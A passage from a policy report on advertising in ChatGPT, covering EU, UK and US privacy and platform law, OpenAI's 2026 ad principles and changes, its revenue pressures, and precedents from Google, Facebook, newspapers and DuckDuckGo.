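| Assess and reduce risks, including from ad systems (Articles 34 and 35) | If very large | Yes |
| Publish a searchable archive of ads (Article 39) | If very large | Yes |

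PPC Land's *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (2026) treats the rules on ads and minors as applying to all the services designated that day, including Reddit and Roblox. The rules' wording supports this for Reddit and Roblox, which the Commission designated as platforms, but not for a service that is only a search engine.

ChatGPT may be both a search engine and an online platform. An online platform stores information at a user's request and makes it available to the public. Custom GPTs, which are versions of ChatGPT that paying users can set up and publish, meet this definition, but private chats do not because the public cannot see them. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) therefore call ChatGPT a hybrid in *Between search and platform*. If the Commission agreed, it would still have to decide whether the bans covered ads throughout ChatGPT or only those beside custom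 GPTs.

The status of ordinary chat is also uncertain. Stan interprets the designation as covering ChatGPT's information retrieval but not its chat (*Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, 2026). Vermeulen and Lemoine think the decision does not separate the two functions, and that chat could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess (*What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, 2026). OpenAI's statement refers only to "ChatGPT search" (quoted in PYMNTS, *ChatGPT Faces Greater Regulatory Oversight by EU*, 2026).

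#### What the label changes

If the ban on sensitive profiling applies, consent cannot lift it. PPC Land's *European Data Protection Board clarifies DSA compliance for marketers* reports that the EDPB takes this view in draft guidelines from September 2025. Nils Rauer, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, calls this view rigid and argues that it could block legitimate uses in specialised sectors. The wording of the ban supports the EDPB's view because it contains no exception for consent. It would therefore be unlawful for a platform to show a user an ad for a support group based on a profile of their illness, even if they had asked for such ads. On a search engine, explicit consent under the GDPR might be enough.

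The duties that clearly apply to ChatGPT are weaker but still useful. OpenAI must assess how its systems for selecting ads affect privacy, minors and users' well-being, and reduce the risks it finds. It must also assess any new function likely to have a critical effect on those risks before launching it. Once these duties apply, introducing personalised ads in Europe could well require such an assessment. The DSA allows OpenAI four months from notification to comply. PPC Land puts the deadline at the end of December 2026, and PYMNTS puts it at the end of January 2027.

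The public ad archive will be harder to build for a chatbot than for a search engine. On a search engine, thousands of people may see an ad in the same form. OpenAI can rewrite a headline to suit each conversation, so an archive that contained only the advertiser's original text would not show what people saw. Il Sole 24 Ore's *The EU's move* (2026) lists the archive among the open questions, along with the duty to offer recommendations that don't use profiling.

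### Combining data, and manipulation

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) applies to "gatekeepers", a few very large technology companies, including Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft. They need users' consent before combining personal data from a designated service, such as Google Search, with data from their other services or from other companies. If Google brought ads based on Gmail bookings to AI Mode in the EU, it would need consent under both the DMA and the GDPR.

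OpenAI was not a gatekeeper under the DMA when the Commission designated ChatGPT under the DSA. Vermeulen and Lemoine say gatekeeper status "no longer looks far-fetched" because the DMA covers search engines, though OpenAI would have to pass a harder test. Gatekeeper status would matter most for custom audiences and purchase data, since those come from outside ChatGPT.

The EU's AI Act bans some forms of manipulation, whatever data they use. An AI system may not distort people's behaviour by using deceptive techniques or exploiting their age, disability or economic situation, if this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Advertising an expensive loan to someone who has just said they are behind on rent might break this rule, even if the ad used only the current thread. Ordinary persuasion is allowed, and a regulator would have to show both the distortion and the harm or likely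 harm. Antena 3's *Ultimele zile fără reclame pe ChatGPT* (2026), a Romanian summary of a Euronews report, noted in August that regulators and courts had not yet fully tested ads in chatbots.

Sandro Gozi, a member of the European Parliament, asked whether existing rules can prevent ads based on sensitive information from AI chats, according to MLex's *OpenAI ads’ use of sensitive information questioned by EU lawmaker Gozi* (2026). His parliamentary question has no legal force. The European Policy Centre's *Who profits when AI earns your trust?* proposes that the EU's planned Digital Fairness Act restrict ads in AI products that people use for emotional support or therapy. Unlike a ban on profiling, this restriction would also apply to contextual ads.

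### The United Kingdom

Britain kept the GDPR's main rules after leaving the EU, including the legal bases and the protection of sensitive data. It also kept the rule on device access. It has no equivalent of the DSA's outright ban on ads based on profiling with sensitive data, so explicit consent can make such ads lawful.

ChatGPT ads reached Britain in June 2026, before the rest of Europe. OpenAI's Europe policy covers British users, and Digiday's *ChatGPT ads land in U.K. as OpenAI outlines EU privacy rules* reports that the company relies on consent for personalised ads. But OpenAI's help page does not list Britain among the places where personalisation is initially unavailable. If OpenAI switched personalisation on for British users without asking them, it would contradict its own policy and would not have their consent under British law.

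The right to object to direct marketing is somewhat clearer in Britain than in the EU. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the privacy regulator, treats ads aimed at particular people as direct marketing, but not ads shown to everyone who visits a website. An ad matched to one question resembles an ad shown to everyone, since anyone who asked the same thing could see it, while an ad matched to 300 messages that only one person could have written looks more like direct marketing. However, the ICO did not draw this distinction with chatbots in mind.

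Britain may loosen its rule requiring consent to store or read information on a device. In July 2025 the ICO asked for views on waiving this requirement for some low-risk advertising. But the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 raised the maximum fine for breaking the rule from £500,000 to £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

### What counts as contextual in the United States?

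The United States has no general federal privacy law, but about 20 states have their own. Many follow Virginia's model, which lets people opt out of "targeted advertising". Virginia defines this as ads based on activity "over time and across nonaffiliated websites or online applications". It exempts some ads, including those "based on the context of a consumer's current search query" or of a visit to a website or app.

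Ben's latest message could count as a current search query, but what he wrote in January could not. His January text is also hard to count as part of a current visit, because he has opened and closed the app hundreds of times since then.

This hardly matters in practice, because Virginia also exempts ads based on activity "within a controller's own websites or online applications". The controller is the company that decides how to use the data. OpenAI can therefore use Ben's whole thread, past chats and memory without offering an opt-out from targeted advertising. Virginia's law distinguishes ads by whether they use OpenAI's own data or outside data, rather than by whether they are contextual or profile-based.

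#### California's "current interaction"

California law comes closer to distinguishing a thread from a profile. It defines "nonpersonalized advertising" as advertising based solely on personal information "derived from the consumer's current interaction with the business", excluding precise location. It doesn't define "interaction".

When a thread runs for months, it is more natural to treat each visit as an interaction than the whole thread. California lists nonpersonalized advertising as an example of "short-term, transient use" and forbids using the information to build a profile, and six months of messages is neither short-term nor transient. OpenAI could argue that a thread is one interaction because the user chose to continue it and the chatbot still uses the earlier messages to answer. That is a fair description of a conversation that lasts an afternoon.

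An ad that fails this test can still be lawful. Californians can opt out of "cross-context behavioral advertising", or ads based on their activity with other businesses. An ad based on old ChatGPT conversations doesn't count as nonpersonalized, but it isn't cross-context either, so the opt-out doesn't cover it.

The phrase "current interaction" matters more for sensitive information. Californians can tell a business to limit its use of details such as their health or religion, but the business may still use them for nonpersonalized advertising. If Ben makes this request, OpenAI could argue that his diagnosis from March is part of the current interaction, and he could answer that the interaction ended in March. No court appears to have decided this question. The limit also doesn't apply to sensitive information that a business uses without trying to infer characteristics about a person, so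 whether it applies also depends on what the ad system tries to infer.

Customer lists are easier to classify. California's privacy regulations give the example of a clothing company that hires a social network to show its ads. The network may not act as the company's service provider if it uses a list of customers' email addresses to find those customers on its platform. Giving the network the list normally counts as sharing data for cross-context advertising, so customers can opt out. But they have to tell the company that supplied the list, and few people would think of contacting that company about an ad in ChatGPT.

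#### Stricter rules on health

Several states protect sensitive data even when an ad is contextual. Virginia requires consent to process data that reveals a health diagnosis. Washington's My Health My Data Act covers health information that a company infers from other data, including through machine learning. It requires consent for uses beyond providing the service a person asked for. The act could apply to an ad system that inferred a pregnancy from questions about cheese and trousers. Washington residents can sue over violations.

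Maryland goes further, allowing a company to use sensitive data only when this is "strictly necessary" for a product or service that the person requested, even if the person consents. Because people ask ChatGPT for advice rather than ads, using a diagnosis to choose an ad seems unlikely to qualify.

A Utah law that took effect in May 2025 comes closest to banning contextual ads in chatbots. A company that offers a mental health chatbot may not use what a person types to decide whether to show an ad, which product to advertise or how to present it, though it may use that input to decide whether to advertise the chatbot itself. The law covers chatbots that people would reasonably expect to provide therapy or help manage a mental health condition. It probably doesn't cover general assistants such as ChatGPT, even though many people use them for those purposes.

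### Enforcing a promise

Where no state law restricts an ad, a company's own promises can still bind it, because the FTC Act bans unfair or deceptive business practices. To prove deception, the FTC has to show that a company's statement or omission was likely to mislead a reasonable customer and was material, meaning likely to affect the customer's choices. It does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

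The FTC would have a strong case if OpenAI told users that turning off ads personalization stopped past chats from influencing ads, but kept using them. People rely on such statements when they change their privacy settings. The case would be weaker if an advertiser, such as a career coach, worked out from a link that a visitor was planning to resign. OpenAI promised not to show advertisers people's chats, and it would have literally kept that promise, so the FTC would have to argue that users reasonably understood it to mean more.

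The FTC brought such a case against BetterHelp, an online therapy service, which agreed in 2023 to pay $7.8 million. The FTC accused it of promising to keep health information private and then sharing it with companies such as Facebook and Snapchat for advertising. The order also banned BetterHelp from sharing health data for ads.

The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive statement. It seeks an order, often lasting 20 years, and can ask a court for penalties of more than $50,000 for each violation of that order. Broken promises are also hard to discover when the evidence is inside the company's systems. A company can avoid breaking promises by promising less, although FTC staff said in 2009 that companies should get people's express consent before applying a material policy change to data they have already collected.

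In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Google's parent company, to explain how they make money from engagement with their companion chatbots and how they use personal information from conversations. The orders were for a study and did not accuse the companies of wrongdoing.

Markey (2026), a Democratic US senator from Massachusetts, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on 22 January that the company "must not repurpose" sensitive exchanges to inform advertising. He also wrote to six other technology executives, according to Euronews' *ChatGPT to start showing ads across Europe next week* (2026). The letter to Altman had no legal force, and OpenAI began showing ads 18 days later.

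### Lawful, unlawful and unsettled

The table applies these rules to adults unless it says otherwise, and assumes that the company has told users accurately what it does.

| Practice | EU | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ad matched to one ordinary question | Probably lawful without consent | Probably lawful without consent | Lawful |
| Ad matched to a thread that runs for months | Unsettled | Unsettled | Generally lawful, but unsettled in California for sensitive details a user has asked to limit |
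| Ad based on past chats and memory | Unlawful without consent | Unlawful without consent, on OpenAI's own stated legal basis | Generally lawful if the data is not sensitive |
| Ad based on a health condition inferred from chats | Unlawful without explicit consent, and banned on online platforms if it involves profiling | Unlawful without explicit consent | Needs consent in some states and appears unlawful in Maryland |
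| Ad aimed through a shop's customer list | Needs consent under OpenAI's policy | Needs consent under OpenAI's policy | Lawful in California unless the customer opts out; less clear under Virginia's wording |
| Profile-based ad to a known minor | Unlawful on platforms, but unsettled for ChatGPT under the DSA | Restricted, but not banned outright | Needs a parent's consent under 13; state rules differ for teenagers |
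| Using chats for ads after promising not to | Unlawful | Unlawful | Unlawful if the promise was material |

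## Do the promises hold when revenue depends on ads?

There is no public evidence that OpenAI has broken the wording of its promises about ads. But during 2026 it added features that few users would have expected from that wording, and its ad revenue is still far below its targets.

### The five principles

OpenAI set out five principles on 16 January 2026 in OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), about three weeks before it showed its first ad:

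- Mission alignment: advertising supports the company's mission, which is to make sure that artificial general intelligence (AI that can match or outdo people at intellectual tasks) benefits everyone.
- Answer independence: ads do not influence answers, and OpenAI labels them and keeps them separate.
- Conversation privacy: OpenAI keeps conversations private from advertisers and never sells them user data.
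- Choice and control: users can turn off personalization and clear the data used for ads, and there will always be a way to avoid ads, including a paid plan without them.
- Long-term value: OpenAI does not optimise for time spent in ChatGPT, and it puts user trust and experience above revenue.

Some of these promises are much easier to check than others. Anyone can see whether ChatGPT still has an ad-free plan, but only OpenAI knows how its managers weigh trust against revenue. The promise of mission alignment rules out almost nothing. AdExchanger reports that OpenAI's Benji Shomair told an industry audience that the mission "actually requires" an ad business. By that reasoning, more ads would always serve the mission.

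OpenAI said in January that its Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans would have no ads, but it permanently committed to only one ad-free paid plan. *ChatGPT Shows Ads* points out that OpenAI could still add ads to the others. Subscribers to Go, another paid plan, already see ads.

OpenAI had also changed its position before. Tangermann recalls in *Another OpenAI Researcher Just Quit in Disgust* that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called ads a "last resort" about two years earlier. Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, calls the reversal a betrayal of a core promise. That is too strong, because calling ads a last resort did not rule them out.

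### What changed in 2026

In the table below, a promise counts as broken if OpenAI does something the wording rules out. It counts as stretched if OpenAI follows the wording but does something a reasonable user would not have expected.

| Date | Change | Effect on the promises |
|---|---|---|
| 9 February | Ad test begins, using past chats and ad history | Stretches January's description of the test |
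| 5 May | Advertisers can pay per click | Leaves them intact |
| 5 May | OpenAI announces tools that report purchases back to it | Stretches choice and control |
| August | Custom audiences | Stretches choice and control |
| September | Sponsored Agents | Leaves answer independence intact, but may stretch conversation privacy |
| October | Visual ads | Leaves them intact |
| October | Measurement by outside companies | Leaves the wording intact |

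In January OpenAI said it would start with ads relevant to "your current conversation". When the test began 24 days later, OpenAI also used past chats and responses to ads. Its principles had mentioned personalization that users could turn off, so this didn't break a promise. But someone who read the description of the test would have expected purely contextual ads.

Click pricing may help OpenAI keep one of its promises. When advertisers pay per view, every extra reply that carries an ad earns money, so OpenAI gains from longer conversations. When they pay per click, a long conversation without a click earns nothing. But click pricing also makes an answer that nudges the user towards the ad more valuable, which gives OpenAI more incentive to weaken answer independence.

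OpenAI also opened its ad system to far more advertisers, after promising in February to be "deliberate about who we allow into the advertiser program". The first advertisers had to commit at least $200,000, according to AdExchanger's *I Asked ChatGPT Where My Ads Were*. The minimum later fell to $50,000, and Axios reports that OpenAI dropped it in May. The Information reports that the number of advertisers rose from 20,000 to more than 100,000 between late August and October. OpenAI is very unlikely to have had people examine each of them closely.

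The purchase-reporting tools and custom audiences mostly bring data into OpenAI, so they don't contradict a promise about what advertisers can see. They fit less well with the January statement that "you control how your data is used", because ChatGPT users have no setting that clearly stops a shop from uploading their email address or reporting what they bought. Custom audiences do respect OpenAI's February promise of "guardrails to prevent narrow ads targeting", since OpenAI requires at least 25,000 matched users.

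OpenAI said in its January announcement that people might soon be able to ask an ad questions directly, so Sponsored Agents, the brand chats that open from an ad, should not have surprised anyone who read it. A clearly labelled brand chat is also separate from ChatGPT's own answers. But OpenAI said in February that advertisers would receive only aggregate information about ad performance, "such as number of views or clicks". If the paid agents report the themes of conversations, as Shomair's comments about the free version suggest, advertisers will also get a rough summary of what people said.

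Visual ads change how ads look and when they appear, but not what anyone learns about the user. Measurement by outside companies is harder to judge, because the conversation privacy promise mentions only advertisers, and a measurement company is not an advertiser. Whether users lose anything depends on what data these companies receive, which the principles do not address.

OpenAI's clearest retreat was to narrow its ban on ads near "health" to "personal health". But it had made the original commitment only for the duration of the test, and had said it would "expand responsibly as safeguards mature", so it could narrow the ban without breaking its word.

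In August OpenAI had called protecting users' trust "our North Star". Its promise to put trust above revenue also came under strain in early December, when its president, Greg Brockman, told staff that the company's "north star" would be "time-discounted revenue", according to Mint's *ChatGPT's free tier to stay, but OpenAI to push subscriptions, ads*. This measure counts both present and future revenue, but gives less weight to money that arrives later. It replaces the number of weekly users as the main measure of success.

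A company can choose a business metric without deciding that revenue wins every dispute, and Brockman also told staff to resist pressures that "get in the way of the mission". Still, the two statements differ on what matters most, and only the one about the metric includes a number that employees can try to raise.

### How strong is the financial pressure?

OpenAI's annualized ad revenue grew from $100 million in March to $1 billion at the end of August, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI's $1 billion ad run rate puts its 2026 target within closer reach*. The company reportedly aims for $2.5 billion in ad revenue in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030.

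It will almost certainly miss the 2026 target, because ads began only in February and the higher rates came late in the year. Suppose, generously, that ads had earned money at a rate of $1 billion a year on every day from the launch to the end of August, and then at the Cyber Monday rate of $3 billion for the rest of the year. The total would be

(204 ÷ 365 × $1 billion) + (122 ÷ 365 × $3 billion) = about $1.6 billion

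The 2030 target of $100 billion is far more demanding. Ad revenue would have to grow from November's rate of $2 billion a year by about 2.7-fold every year for four years. The target works out to about $83 a year for each of ChatGPT's current 1.2 billion weekly users, compared with less than $2 now. OpenAI could close some of that gap by attracting more users and showing more ads, but it would probably also have to earn much more from each ad. Using more personal data is one way to do that.

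OpenAI's losses are harder to establish. According to Christopher's *What ChatGPT maker OpenAI's IPO plans mean for the future*, the company filed confidentially for a stock market listing in June. The public cannot read the filing, so the figures come from leaks and from documents that journalists have seen.

| Period | Revenue | Operating loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | $13.07 billion | $20.92 billion |
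| Third quarter of 2026 | $10 billion | $10.9 billion |

The 2025 figures come from leaked audited accounts described in Tolomia's *OpenAI's leaked financials reveal soaring losses as it prepares to go public* (2026). The quarterly figures come from investor documents, according to Jin's *OpenAI Continues to Suffer Heavy Losses as Revenue Rises to $10 Billion*. The accounts also show a net loss of $38.5 billion for 2025, but this is a poor guide to the company's health because most of it came from accounting charges related to OpenAI's old corporate structure. Without those and other non-cash items, the loss was $8 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Financials Leaked Ahead Of IPO*.

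Ads cannot yet cover OpenAI's losses. At $2 billion a year, they bring in $500 million a quarter, which is less than 5% of the latest quarterly operating loss. OpenAI does expect ads to improve its margins, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Revenue Hits $10 Billion As Losses Mount* (2026).

The pressure on OpenAI to break its promises comes from investors' expectations, not from a need to survive. Gupta reports that the company holds more than $130 billion. But it hopes to list its shares in 2027, and its total revenue at the end of November was about 20% below its internal goal. Advertising is one of the few parts of the business that is growing quickly, so it is an obvious place to look for more revenue.

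### Hitzig's case against the plan

Zoë Hitzig, an economist who had spent two years helping shape how OpenAI built and priced its models, resigned on the day the ad test began. She explained her decision two days later in a *New York Times* essay, *OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit*, as reported in *OpenAI researcher quits over ChatGPT ads, warns of "Facebook" path* (Edwards, 2026).

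Hitzig accepts that models are expensive to run and that ads can help pay for them, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026). But her concern is what people have already told ChatGPT about their health, relationships and beliefs. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* quotes her calling this "an archive of human candor that has no precedent". People were so open partly because they thought the chatbot had no hidden motive. Ads based on that archive could manipulate them "in ways we don't have the tools to understand, let alone prevent".

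She expected the first ads to follow OpenAI's principles but predicted that later versions would not, because a company that comes to depend on ad revenue has a growing reason to override its own rules. Her example was Facebook, which once promised people control over their data and a vote on its policies, and gave up both commitments as its ad business grew.

Hitzig also rejects the idea that OpenAI has to choose between ads and a service only for people who can pay, and proposes three alternatives. Businesses that profit from AI could subsidise free access for everyone else. If a company does sell ads, an independent body could have binding power over how it uses conversations. Or a trust or cooperative with a legal duty to users could control their data.

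Hitzig's experience makes her a well-informed critic, but her essay offers a forecast, not evidence of a breach. Ten months later, the forecast is partly right, because OpenAI now uses a wider range of data and gives advertisers more tools. As far as anyone outside the company knows, it has not given an advertiser the text of a private chat or let an ad change an answer.

### OpenAI's reply

OpenAI argues that breaking users' trust would hurt its business. Shomair ranks OpenAI's priorities as user trust, then user value, then advertiser value, and argues that advertiser value depends on the other two. Digiday reports that Samantha Jacobson, who manages OpenAI's advertising partnerships, told an industry conference that the company would protect trust even if that reduced its revenue.

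Shomair said that partners had asked for things that OpenAI "just can't" do, but he did not say what they were. The best-documented refusal is that OpenAI does not give advertisers reports on users' prompts or inferred intentions. This makes its ads harder to evaluate, and OpenAI probably loses some sales as a result.

That is real evidence, but the refusal also benefits OpenAI commercially. Advertisers who can't see the queries must rely on OpenAI to choose the right conversations, and they can't take what they learn to a competitor. In The AI Ad Economy's *OpenAI is Opening the Window on Its Ad Ambitions* (2026), Asad Awan, who leads the ad business, explains that OpenAI does the matching itself because it does not share conversations. In the same interview, Shomair adds that partners supply budgets, bids and ads, while OpenAI decides where the ads go. Keeping conversations private therefore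 also helps OpenAI control the market.

The refusal may not be permanent either. According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI's help page for users says the company may later give advertisers more measurement data, as long as it protects users' privacy. A more convincing test would be whether OpenAI turns down a request purely for users' sake and publishes the cost.

OpenAI also cites its own measurements, but it has not published the figures. In March it reported no effect on "consumer trust metrics" and said that people seldom dismissed ads, and in August it said these measures remained strong. Even good figures would reveal little about most of what matters here, because users can't see it and can lose trust only over things they notice.

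### What happened at Google and Facebook

In a 1998 paper, two years before Google began selling ads, its founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, predicted that ad-funded search engines would be "inherently biased towards the advertisers and away from the needs of the consumers". Their example was a search for "cellular phone" whose top result was a study of how phones distract drivers. That result would be hard to defend to phone companies that were paying for ads. They also warned that a search engine could slightly favour friendly companies and that hardly anyone would be able to tell.

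Google then built the world's largest search-ad business. There is no good evidence that it ever sold places in its unpaid results, so in this narrow sense it has kept ads and results separate. It did less well at keeping ads easy to recognise. It first marked them with coloured backgrounds, then replaced these with a small label. In 2013 FTC staff told search companies that the difference between ads and ordinary results had become less noticeable. In 2020 Google tried a design that made ads and results look even more alike, then partly reversed it after complaints.

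The wall was also weaker against Google's own commercial interests than against outside advertisers. In 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for promoting its own shopping service in search results and demoting rivals, and the EU's top court upheld the fine in 2024. Emails released in a US antitrust case show that in 2019, when revenue was falling short, Google's head of search complained that his team was becoming too involved with ads. The emails show that a missed revenue target can bring a company's product and ads teams closer together, which is relevant to OpenAI now, but they don't prove that Google made its results worse to sell ads.

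The closest parallel to ChatGPT is Google's treatment of personal data after it bought the ad network DoubleClick in 2008. For eight years, Google kept DoubleClick's browsing records separate from the names in Google accounts. Its privacy policy promised not to combine them unless people opted in. In June 2016, Google openly replaced that policy with one that dropped the promise. It used a consent screen to ask existing account holders to accept the change, but turned the new setting on by default for new accounts.

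In 2017, however, Google announced that it would stop scanning Gmail messages to personalise ads, partly to reassure businesses that paid for its email service. That commitment also lasted for years, but Google is now testing ads for people who connect Gmail to AI Mode.

Facebook's record is worse. In 2011 the FTC accused it of deceiving users, including by sharing personal information with advertisers after promising not to. Facebook settled without a fine and accepted a 20-year order. An app developer later collected data on up to 87 million people and passed it to the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the order. People had also given Facebook their phone numbers to secure their accounts, and the FTC accused it of using those numbers for advertising.

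The penalty was a record, but only about 9% of Facebook's revenue for the previous year. Courts may be getting tougher. A New Mexico judge has ordered Facebook's parent company, Meta, to pay $25 billion for misleading users about how it handled their data, AdExchanger reports.

Facebook in those years let outside developers take users' data away, whereas OpenAI keeps conversations on its own systems, so ChatGPT's ads are less likely to lead to a scandal like Cambridge Analytica. A gradual change like Google's in 2016 is more likely, because OpenAI could make it lawfully and announce it in advance.

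### Walls that held

Newspapers have tried to keep advertising separate from reporting for more than a century, with mixed success. In 1954 General Motors withdrew its advertising from the *Wall Street Journal* after the paper published details of its unreleased cars. The *Journal* did not back down, and General Motors soon resumed advertising.

In 2006, the economists Jonathan Reuter and Eric Zitzewitz tested this more systematically by comparing publications' recommendations of investment funds with the funds' spending on ads. In three personal-finance magazines, funds that advertised more were more likely to get a favourable mention. They found no such link in the *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal*. The same advertisers bought space in both kinds of publication, so whether ads influence coverage can depend on the publication.

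One likely reason is that a national newspaper sells ads to many industries and can offend one of them without losing much ad revenue, while a finance magazine depends heavily on fund companies. ChatGPT is more like the newspaper. With more than 100,000 advertisers, OpenAI has little reason to change an answer to please a particular shoe company. But having many advertisers doesn't discourage changes that raise revenue from all of them at once, such as answers that encourage people to shop.

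Journalists also enforce the separation between news and advertising themselves. In 1999 the *Los Angeles Times* published a special issue about a new sports arena and shared the profits with the arena. When reporters found out, hundreds signed a protest, the publisher apologised, and the paper published a long investigation of its own conduct. Reporters can do this because they share a professional code and know how to publish what they learn. Engineers who work on ads have no equivalent tradition, though Hitzig's resignation shows that some AI researchers are willing to speak out.

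Search engines are a closer comparison to ChatGPT. DuckDuckGo has sold ads matched to the search query for well over a decade without building profiles of its users. Its record is good, but in 2022 a researcher found that the company's separate web browser let some Microsoft trackers through because of a contract with Microsoft, which supplies DuckDuckGo's ads. The company published an explanation and began blocking more of the trackers within months.

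DuckDuckGo has a stronger reason than most companies to keep its promise. People choose it for privacy, so it could lose most of its business after a serious breach. It has stayed small, with revenue of a little over $100 million a year when it last gave a figure. Its example shows that a company can support itself with contextual ads, but not that one can earn $100 billion from them.

### A simple model of credibility

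These cases fit a simple calculation. Let G be the money a company would make by breaching a wall, L the loss it would suffer if someone found out, and p the chance that someone does. A company that cares only about money keeps the wall while

G < p × L

So the chance of detection has to be greater than G ÷ L. The table uses invented gains and a loss of $2 billion, about the largest fine the GDPR would allow for a company with $50 billion in annual revenue.

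| Gain from a breach | Loss if detected | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| $200 million | $2 billion | More than 10% |
| $600 million | $2 billion | More than 30% |
| $10 billion | $2 billion | Even certain detection is not enough |

The gain from breaking a promise rises with the size of the ad business. A breach that increased ad revenue by 10% would be worth $200 million a year at OpenAI's November rate, $600 million if ads brought in $6 billion, and $10 billion at the 2030 target. A promise can therefore become less credible as ad revenue grows, even if its wording stays the same.

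The loss may grow too, since a bigger business has more customers to lose and European fines can rise with revenue. If the gain and the loss grow at the same rate, the required chance of detection doesn't change. The danger is greatest when the loss is a fixed sum, such as a settlement that seemed large before the company grew.

Delay also weakens the deterrent. A company that discounts future money at 10% a year treats a $2 billion loss five years away as about $1.24 billion today. The chance of detection needed to deter it then rises from 10% to 16% for the smaller gain and from 30% to 48% for the $600 million one. These figures are higher if the company collects the gain every year until someone notices. How heavily OpenAI discounts the future in its new revenue measure therefore deserves scrutiny. A low discount rate would give substantial weight to customers OpenAI might lose in 2031.

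Nobody has measured these amounts for OpenAI, and the model leaves out a lot. For example, some employees would refuse to take part in a breach at any price, and they make detection more likely because they can resign and talk about it.

It is most useful for understanding changes that a company announces. Everyone could see that OpenAI had added custom audiences, so the chance of detection was 100%, but the loss was close to zero because no promise clearly ruled them out. A company under pressure will usually lose less by stretching a vague promise in public than by breaking a clear one in secret. OpenAI's record in 2026 and Google's 2016 policy change both fit this pattern.

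### Ways to make the promises binding

A promise has to be precise before anyone can enforce it. "You control how your data is used" is too vague to break. OpenAI could promise instead that an advertiser's customer list will never affect the ads of someone who has turned personalization off. A regulator or an auditor could check whether OpenAI kept that promise.

Audits make a breach more likely to be detected. If outsiders would notice a breach only 10% of the time, a $600 million gain outweighs an expected loss of $200 million. An audit that raised the chance to 40% would increase the expected loss to $800 million, more than the gain. Audits deter breaches this way only if auditors can see the relevant systems and publish what they find. Facebook's 2011 settlement required regular outside assessments of its privacy controls. The accounting firm PwC carried them out and judged the controls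 effective for a period that included Facebook's discovery of the Cambridge Analytica problem.

Contracts can raise the amount a company loses if it is caught breaking a promise. Suppose OpenAI wrote its principles into its terms of use and promised $5 to every user affected by a breach. A breach affecting all 1.2 billion weekly users would cost $6 billion on top of the original $2 billion loss, and the chance of detection needed to deter a breach worth $600 million would fall from 30% to 7.5%. But courts may refuse to enforce payments far greater than the harm. Companies also normally reserve the right to change their terms, so the contract would have to prevent OpenAI from weakening the promise for conversations that people had already had.

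Legal orders also increase what a company loses by breaking its promises, and the company can't rewrite them. But the FTC normally issues an order after accusing a company of deception, so orders are a better remedy for a second offence than for a first. Even then, Facebook's order did not prevent the violations for which it paid $5 billion.

Governance rights change who makes the decision. An independent board could refuse a $600 million breach even if nobody would ever discover it, provided its members did not share in the gain. That condition is hard to meet. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation can appoint the company's directors, but it also received about a quarter of the shares in the 2025 restructuring, so it benefits when ad revenue rises.

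Giving users a vote can easily fail, even if it seems more independent. In 2012 about 670,000 people voted on changes to Facebook's policies, including the abolition of such votes, and nearly nine in ten opposed them. Facebook could still make the changes, and did, because the result was binding only if 30% of users, or roughly 300 million people, took part. A small board with a legal duty to users, access to internal records and a veto over new uses of conversations would be more practical, and it resembles what Hitzig proposed.

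A pledge to carry no ads removes most of the gain from favoring advertisers, because the company has none. It also removes the need to enforce a separation between ads and answers. But the company can withdraw the pledge. WhatsApp's founders explained in 2012 why they would not sell ads, Facebook bought the company two years later, and WhatsApp began showing ads in 2025.

Anthropic has made its pledge harder to abandon by advertising it. After its Super Bowl commercials mocked ads in chatbots, daily downloads of Claude rose from about 63,000 in January to a peak of about 225,000 in February, AdExchanger reports. Users who came for that reason could leave if Anthropic changed its mind. The company can also afford to wait, since it had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of only $567 million. The pledge would be much harder to keep if sales to businesses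 fell for a long time.
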